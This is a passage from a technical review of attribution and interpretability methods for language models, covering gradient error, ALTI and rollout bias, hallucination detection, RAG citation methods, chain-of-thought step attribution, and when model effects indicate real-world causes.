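The gradient misses half of the effect because the curve gets steeper along the way. Adding a term for the curvature fixes the estimate here. In a real network the curve is more complicated, so Zhang and Wang also tried dividing the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one. They measured the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of effects:

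| Model and task | Gradient estimate | One correction | Five smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

Errors of this size can hide important components. One head in GPT-2 has the seventh-largest effect of all heads on the task of choosing the right name. The gradient estimate underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, and the correction raised it to 12th. On factual recall, the error was still almost half of the range even with five steps, so the correction isn't a general solution.

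Zhang and Wang's most important finding is that the error came mainly from how the rest of the network responded to the change, rather than from the curvature of the component itself, such as a neuron's activation function. Curvature measured at the component had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature that mattered, and correcting for the component's curvature produced errors of more than 750%. Their experiments concern heads and neurons, not input words, but context-mixing scores face a similar problem. These scores are shares that describe how a layer formed its output, so they can't include how later layers would react if that output changed.

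Two real interventions can also disagree with each other. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* ranks tokens by several methods, swaps in their internal vectors from a reference run, and compares the rankings with the resulting fall in the log-probability of the correct word. The test used 2,000 texts, and these are the rank correlations:

| Ranking method | GPT-J 6B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
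| HETA | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Causal tracing, which ranks by interventions alone | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| HETA without its context-mixing part | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Attention rollout | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gradients | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Causal tracing also relies on interventions, yet its scores correlated with the effects of this one at only about 0.6. An attribution score that correlates at less than 1 on such a test may therefore be partly measuring a different effect. Rollout also did better here than on any of Jin and colleagues' datasets. They suggest that its bias towards early words lowered its performance more in their prompts, where the relevant record could appear anywhere.

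HETA's lead is harder to interpret because its score includes the effect of masking each token, so part of its agreement with another intervention is built in. Masking can't explain the whole lead, since the version without the context-mixing part still includes masking and reached only 0.53. Some of the paper's numbers also call for caution. It reports values of up to 5.10 for a separate measure of how well the scores match the relevant passage, but the measure can't exceed 1 as the paper defines it.

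In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) compare removal and replacement directly. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of symbols, such as 50 Bs followed by 150 Cs, and measured how changing the counts shifted the model's preference between two unrelated words. They then looked for small sets of attention heads responsible for the shift. They removed a set by setting its heads' outputs to zero, and replaced it by substituting the heads' average outputs from prompts with the other counts.

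Setting a head's value to zero and replacing it with a value from another prompt can give different results. Suppose the output is the larger of two heads' values, and both values are 1. Setting the first head's value to zero leaves the output at 1 because the second head's value is still 1, so the first head seems irrelevant. Replacing the first head's value with a 3 from another prompt raises the output to 3.

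In the experiment, the tests mostly but not always gave similar results. When all the Cs came first, a set of 12 heads scored 0.66 for removal and 0.76 for replacement, where 1 would mean the heads accounted for the whole shift. The order of the symbols mattered more. When Li and colleagues took eight heads selected for one ordering and tested replacement on another, the scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89. A negative score means the replacement matched the shift worse than doing nothing. A causal claim that is correct for one kind of prompt may therefore be wrong for another, even when both contain the same symbols in the same numbers.

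They also prove that if the rest of the model hardly responds to an intervention, the amounts that heads add to a logit predict about what effect removal and replacement will have. The error can't be larger than the bound on that response. But they stress that nothing about the architecture guarantees a small response. Even though the model adds up the outputs of its heads, later layers and the final normalisation can react to a change in any of them.

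### The missing test of ALTI

None of these studies compares ALTI or ALTI-Logit scores with the measured effects of changing individual words in a decoder. Jin and colleagues cite ALTI but leave it out of their main comparison because it changes the weights in the network of routes rather than how they are combined. The evidence in the 2022 ALTI paper comes from deleting groups of words from the inputs to BERT and two related models. Arras and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on Llama 3, but they compared its scores with the rules of grammar rather than with the effects of interventions.

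ALTI's results for BERT may not carry over to decoders. ALTI combines its layers by the same multiplication as rollout, so its scores also add up every route. Rollout can be pictured as a random walk that starts at the answer. In a decoder, the walk can only move to earlier positions, so the more often it moves, the closer to the beginning it ends.

A rough calculation for a 28-layer decoder and a 200-token prompt shows how large this bias could be if attention spread evenly over all the positions it can read. With rollout's fixed half for attention, the walk would end at practically the first token on average. ALTI uses measured shares, which give more weight to the residual connection. If context made up 18.8% of each layer's mixture, as Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT, the walk would end about 13 tokens from the start on average, which is a weaker bias than rollout's but still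 a strong one. Real attention isn't even, and ALTI gives little credit to start markers with nearly empty values, so the true bias could be much smaller and would have to be measured.

Researchers could test this fairly easily with Jin and colleagues' prompts and replacement effects. They would put ALTI's shares in place of the attention weights and combine them in one version by multiplication and in the other by the best single route. If only the second version predicted the replacement effects well, the shares would be informative and the multiplication would be the problem.

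ALTI-Logit would need a test with signed effects, since its scores can be negative. It could do better than RIFT on such a test, because it starts from how much each position raises or lowers the logit. However, it divides those amounts among the input words using ALTI's product of shares, so any bias towards early words would affect its scores too.

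## Claims made from attribution scores in practice

People use attribution scores to flag bad translations, to cite sources for a chatbot's answers and to find the decisive steps in a model's reasoning. Some of these uses need only a score that correlates with a problem, while others need a measured causal effect. People often describe the results without making clear which of the two they have.

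### "The translation drew little on the source"

A translation model writes one token at a time, using both the source sentence and the target prefix, which is the part of the translation it has already written. Sometimes it hallucinates, meaning it produces a fluent translation that has little to do with the source. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) extended ALTI to these models to see how much each prediction draws on the source and the prefix.

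Their method, ALTI+, accounts for the two attention blocks in each decoder layer. The first mixes the vectors of the target prefix. The second, called cross-attention, adds vectors from the source, while its residual connection carries over the result of the first block. ALTI+ computes proximity shares for the second block. If the residual connection gets 0.6, the source tokens share the other 0.4, and ALTI+ divides the 0.6 among the prefix tokens according to their shares in the first block. It then combines the layers by rollout. The source contribution is the sum of the source tokens' final scores.

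Ferrando and colleagues provoked hallucinations in a German–English translation model by inserting an unknown-word token into the target prefix. They counted a case as a hallucination if the translation's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from at least 20 to at most 3. The source contribution dropped in these cases, and they concluded that the model largely ignores the source when it hallucinates.

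This conclusion goes further than the experiment. They changed the prefix and watched the score, but they didn't change the source to see whether the hallucinated translation would stay the same. A source contribution is also a share, so it can fall because the prefix adds more, even if the source adds just as much as before:

| Source adds | Prefix adds | Source contribution | Fall in output without the source |
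|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.25 | 2 |

The score can still be useful for detecting hallucinations. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) reports that low source contribution detected the most severe hallucinations twice as well as previous methods. Using the score to choose between alternative translations removed as many hallucinations as using COMET-QE, a separate model that estimates translation quality. Comparing the meanings of the source and the translation with another outside model worked even better. That model has no access to the translation model's internals, so a good detector doesn't have to measure what the translation model relied on. *HalOmi* (2023) instead looks for omissions by averaging how much each source token contributed to the translation, because a token that contributed little may have been left out.

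Using low source contribution as a warning sign of hallucination requires calibration for each language. In a multilingual model, Ferrando and colleagues found a much lower source contribution for translations from English into Zulu and Xhosa than into French and Spanish. They suspect that the model is closer to hallucinating in Zulu and Xhosa, but say that this needs more research. If good Zulu translations also score low, a single threshold for all languages would wrongly flag many of them.

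False alarms can also outnumber correct flags when the problem is rare. Suppose 1% of translations are hallucinations, and a low score flags 80% of these and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 translations, it flags 8 hallucinations and about 50 translations that are not hallucinations. A reviewer then has only about 58 translations to read, but a low score doesn't show that a translation is probably a hallucination.

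Researchers can use the score as a warning only if they have labelled translations from the same model and language pair in which low scores are more common among hallucinations. With the invented figures above, an accurate report would be: "The source contribution is low, and scores this low are 16 times as common among hallucinations as among other translations." To claim that the translation hardly depended on the source, they would have to replace the source with an unrelated sentence and find that the probability of the same translation barely changed.

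### "This passage produced this answer"

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering. A citation can mean that a document supports the answer or that it influenced the model. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind of attribution corroborative and the second contributive. A model may answer from memory without using a document that supports the answer. It may also misread a document and give an answer that the document doesn't support.

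Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, developed a method called MIRAGE to find the documents that influenced an answer. It has two steps:

1. Run the model on its own answer with and without the documents, and measure how far the probabilities change at each token. Flag the tokens where the change is at least one standard deviation above the answer's average.
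2. For each flagged token, find the token the model would have chosen without the documents. Compute how sensitive the gap between the two tokens' probabilities is to each document token, and cite the documents that contain the most influential ones, such as the top 5%.

The first step measures a causal effect, but of all the documents together. The second step ranks document tokens by the length of their gradients, which reflects tiny changes and has no sign. Neither step removes the cited document alone. The threshold is also relative, so if the changes at four tokens are 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.01, MIRAGE flags the last one, even though the documents made almost no difference at any of them.

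In a test on short answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human annotators 83.4% of the time without calibration. A much larger model trained to judge whether one text follows from another reached 84.2% with machine translation. But the annotators judged whether each document supported the answer, so agreement with them is evidence that MIRAGE identifies documents that corroborate the answer, and only indirect evidence that it identifies documents that influenced it.

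In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, a model answered that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms, but according to one of its documents, entering the code stops the siren once it has gone off. The text-comparison model cited this document, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this in MIRAGE's favour because the document doesn't support the answer. Yet the answering model may well have taken the keypad and the code from this document and garbled the rest, in which case the document did influence the answer. Deleting the document and running the model again would have settled the question.

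#### Removing one sentence at a time

Li and colleagues do delete text. Their method, ARC-JSD, removes each sentence of the documents in turn, runs the model on the same answer, and compares the probabilities at every token with those from the full prompt. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), where P and Q are the two sets of probabilities:

```
KL(P, Q)  = sum over possible tokens of P x log2(P / Q)
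JSD(P, Q) = 1/2 KL(P, M) + 1/2 KL(Q, M)

M = (P + Q) / 2
```

Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 bits if the two probability distributions are identical and 1 bit if they don't overlap. KL divergence, which MIRAGE uses in its first step, has no upper limit and becomes very large when a token's probability falls to nearly zero. ARC-JSD adds up the Jensen-Shannon divergences over the whole answer and cites the sentence with the highest total. For "A mosquito has two wings", it cited a sentence that mentions "a pair of wings", and the largest divergence was at "two".

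ARC-JSD identified the human-labeled relevant sentence more often than MIRAGE, ALTI-Logit and a third method, with an average gain of about 10.7%. Again, the labels mark the sentence that contains the answer, which may not be the one the model used. A divergence also has no sign, so a sentence that contradicted the answer could score as high as one that supported it. Li and colleagues therefore checked the direction and found that removing the top-scoring sentence lowered the likelihood of the answer more than removing any other.

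They also used the divergence to find attention heads that respond to the cited sentence. Masking the ten highest-scoring heads changed the answers by 2.23 on average, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The results for random heads varied by ±0.76, so this is weaker support than the results from removing sentences.

If every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, Li and colleagues suggest telling the user that the model used no evidence passage. This is better than citing the highest-scoring sentence anyway, but it fails when two passages contain the same fact, as search results often do. As in the OR case, removing either passage alone may change nothing, which would wrongly suggest that the model answered from memory. MIRAGE's first step would detect the model's dependence on the passages because it removes them all at once. A sensible procedure would include this step as well as scoring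 each sentence separately.

#### Splitting a token's probability

*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) aims to detect hallucinations in such systems without removing anything. It divides the probability of each answer token among seven sources: the question, the documents, the earlier part of the answer, the latest token, the feedforward blocks, the final normalisation and the initial token vector. The method applies the model's output matrix after every block, reads off the probability the token would have at that point, and attributes the change to that block.

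These credits add up exactly to the final probability, but they depend on the order of the blocks. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and each of two blocks adds 2 to the logit of one of them:

| Stage | Probability | Credit | Fall in final probability if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| First block | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Second block | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first block gets almost four times as much credit as the second, although removing either one would have the same effect if the other's output stayed the same. TPA then divides the credit for attention among the heads, and divides each head's share among tokens by attention weight. A document token whose value vector is zero can therefore get credit for content it did not supply.

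The scores can still be useful for detection. Lu and colleagues average them by part of speech, so that reliance on the documents for nouns is one feature and reliance on them for numbers is another. They then train a classifier on these features using labelled answers. On answers from Mistral-7B, the classifier reached an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the best alternative. On Qwen3-8B, it also did better than the alternatives, but its F1 score was only 0.60.

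However, the same classifier signal can mean different things in different models. A large credit for the final normalisation on numbers pointed to a hallucination in Llama2-7B but to a correct answer in Llama2-13B. The scores can support a statement such as "this model often hallucinates answers with this pattern", but not "the model ignored the documents".

Before claiming that a passage produced an answer, a writer should at least delete that passage, keep the question and the other passages, and check that the answer's probability falls by clearly more than when an irrelevant passage of similar length is deleted. The writer could then report, "Without the second passage, the probability of this answer falls from 0.9 to 0.3." If two passages contain the same fact, the claim should be about the pair. "The second passage supports this answer" is a different claim, which a careful reader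 can check without running the model.

### "This step of the reasoning led to the answer"

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and it is tempting to read the chain as an account of how they got there. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested how much each written step matters to the later ones. Their method, AttriCoT, works like this:

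1. Split the question, the reasoning and the answer into units, such as sentences.
2. Delete one unit, leave all the others as they were, and run the model on the remaining text.
3. Record how the average log probability per token changes for every later unit.
4. Repeat for each unit, then fit a linear model that predicts each unit's log probability from which earlier units are present.

With one deletion per unit and without the optional penalty on large coefficients, the linear model has exactly enough coefficients to reproduce the measurements, so each coefficient is the fall in log probability when that unit is missing. These scores are therefore measured effects and don't need a separate argument to connect them to the output.

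Wei and colleagues then deleted up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the total fall in log probability. They compared AttriCoT with Thought Anchors, an earlier method that masks sentences and measures the change in the whole distribution, with asking a language model to rank the steps, and with a shortcut that changes attention weights in a single layer instead of deleting text. These are the results for school mathematics problems, where higher is better:

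| Method | DS-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 166.6 |
| Thought Anchors (better version) | 195.6 | 161.3 |
| Ranking by a language model (best result) | 135.8 | 72.1 |
| Attention shortcut | 107.1 | 58.3 |

AttriCoT led in nearly every combination of four models and five datasets. Some of its lead comes from the test itself, which deletes text and measures log probability, as AttriCoT does. The weak result for the attention shortcut is more informative. The shortcut also intervenes on the model, but only at one layer, which was not a good substitute for deleting the step.

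Even a measured effect has to be described correctly, since AttriCoT keeps the later steps exactly as the model first wrote them. Take this short chain:

```
step 1:  Six pens cost 12 euros, so one costs 2 euros.
step 2:  Ten pens cost 10 x 2 = 20 euros.
answer:  20 euros
```

Deleting step 1 would probably have almost no direct effect on the answer, because step 2 still contains the result. The total effect also depends on what the model would write for step 2 without step 1. It might make a mistake, or it might work out the price of a pen again. To measure the total effect, researchers have the model continue the reasoning many times, which takes far more compute than scoring existing text. AttriCoT records that step 1 affects step 2 and that step 2 affects the answer, but multiplying the two effects wouldn't generally give the total effect, for the same reason that rollout's products don't.

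AttriCoT measures the log probability of the exact words in a later step, so a fall can also reflect wording. Deleting a sentence could lower the probability just because the next sentence began with "therefore". This is less of a problem when the outcome is a short final answer. Even if deleting a sentence changes the outcome, the model may not have reasoned in the way the sentence describes. The sentence may help only because it repeats a number that the model needs to copy.

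Wei and colleagues found that the question's influence relative to earlier steps was high at the start, dropped, and rose again in the middle or later part of the reasoning. They think the rise reflects the models checking a result against the question. The measurements don't show this, and they say that they still plan to confirm it.

AttriCoT's scores support a claim such as "With the rest of the reasoning unchanged, deleting step 2 lowered the answer's log probability by 0.7 per token." To claim that step 2 led to the answer, one would need at least to generate repeated continuations from that point, with and without the step. A suitable report might then be "The model reached this answer in 17 of 20 runs with step 2 and in 4 of 20 without it."

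### "This feature causes the outcome in the world"

*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the question of when an effect in a model indicates a cause in the world with the example of a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the prediction, as anyone can confirm by running the model, but banning ice cream wouldn't prevent drownings.

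Janzing and colleagues argue for filling in a dropped input without regard to the other inputs, which suits a model because one can set each of its inputs separately. In the world, as *Causal Shapley Values* emphasises, changing one feature may change another. For example, if a model predicts blood pressure from exercise and weight, raising the exercise input leaves the weight input unchanged, but a person who exercises more may also lose weight.

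Cheng and colleagues study the average change in a model's prediction when someone switches a feature from 0 to 1 and keeps all other features fixed. They prove that this average is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that four conditions hold:

- The statistical dependencies in the data match the causal relationships that generated it.
- The model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.
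- The data include every relevant variable.
- None of the features is a consequence of the outcome.

If the weather explains the link between ice cream sales and drownings, ice cream sales have zero effect in a model whose data include the weather, but a nonzero effect when the weather is missing, because they then act as a proxy for it.

For data with missing variables, Cheng and colleagues prove a weaker result, accepting such a stand-in in place of the missing cause. By this standard, ice cream sales would count as a correct finding. That may be fine for judging whether a model has picked up something real, but it doesn't help someone decide what to change.

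In simulations with complete data, the features with an effect matched the true direct causes in 93% to 99% of cases. However, the printed formula for this measure can't give a result below 100%. The intended measure was presumably the fraction of true causes that had an effect in the model. If so, a model in which every feature had an effect would score 100%, so the results give little information about false positives.

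In another experiment, they trained two models on the same simulated insurance records to predict the cost of damage to a car. In these records, the direct causes of the cost are the damage, the car's value and theft. Both models were 98.6% accurate, but their largest effects differed. In one, the six features with the largest effects all described damage or theft. In the other, a severe accident and a moderate accident ranked fourth and fifth, although accidents aren't a direct cause. The effects in both models are real, but the records come from only one causal process, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model's effects match that process.

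The condition about consequences matters for text. If the outcome is how bad a meal was, the words of a review are consequences of the meal, so their effect on BERT's prediction can't show what made the meal bad. The words may well be causes, though, if the outcome is the label a human reader gave the review. Cheng and colleagues discuss this second case for image labels, where a model that relies on the background is suspect even if its labels are usually right.

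Sarpong and Commey list three causal claims they found in published applied work: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score, and that the feature matters more than another to the underlying phenomenon. They argue that all three require strong assumptions about how the data arose. This seems too strict for the first two, which are about the model and which anyone with access to it can test. Only the third needs knowledge of the world. The second claim is often false, though. Even in a linear model, gradient times input gives the amount a feature added to the prediction, not the effect of raising it by one unit.

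Their proposed checklist for attribution studies would prevent some of these mistakes. Researchers would state which output the scores refer to, what they compared the input with, and whether they clipped or rescaled the scores. A researcher who has described the output as "the model's predicted number of drownings" is less likely to treat the scores as evidence about actual drownings.

A claim about the world needs at least a good case, based on knowledge of the subject, that conditions like Cheng and colleagues' hold. An experiment on the feature itself would be much better. Without either, the claim should only be about the model, such as "Raising the sales figure by 10%, with the other inputs unchanged, raises the predicted number of drownings by 2%."
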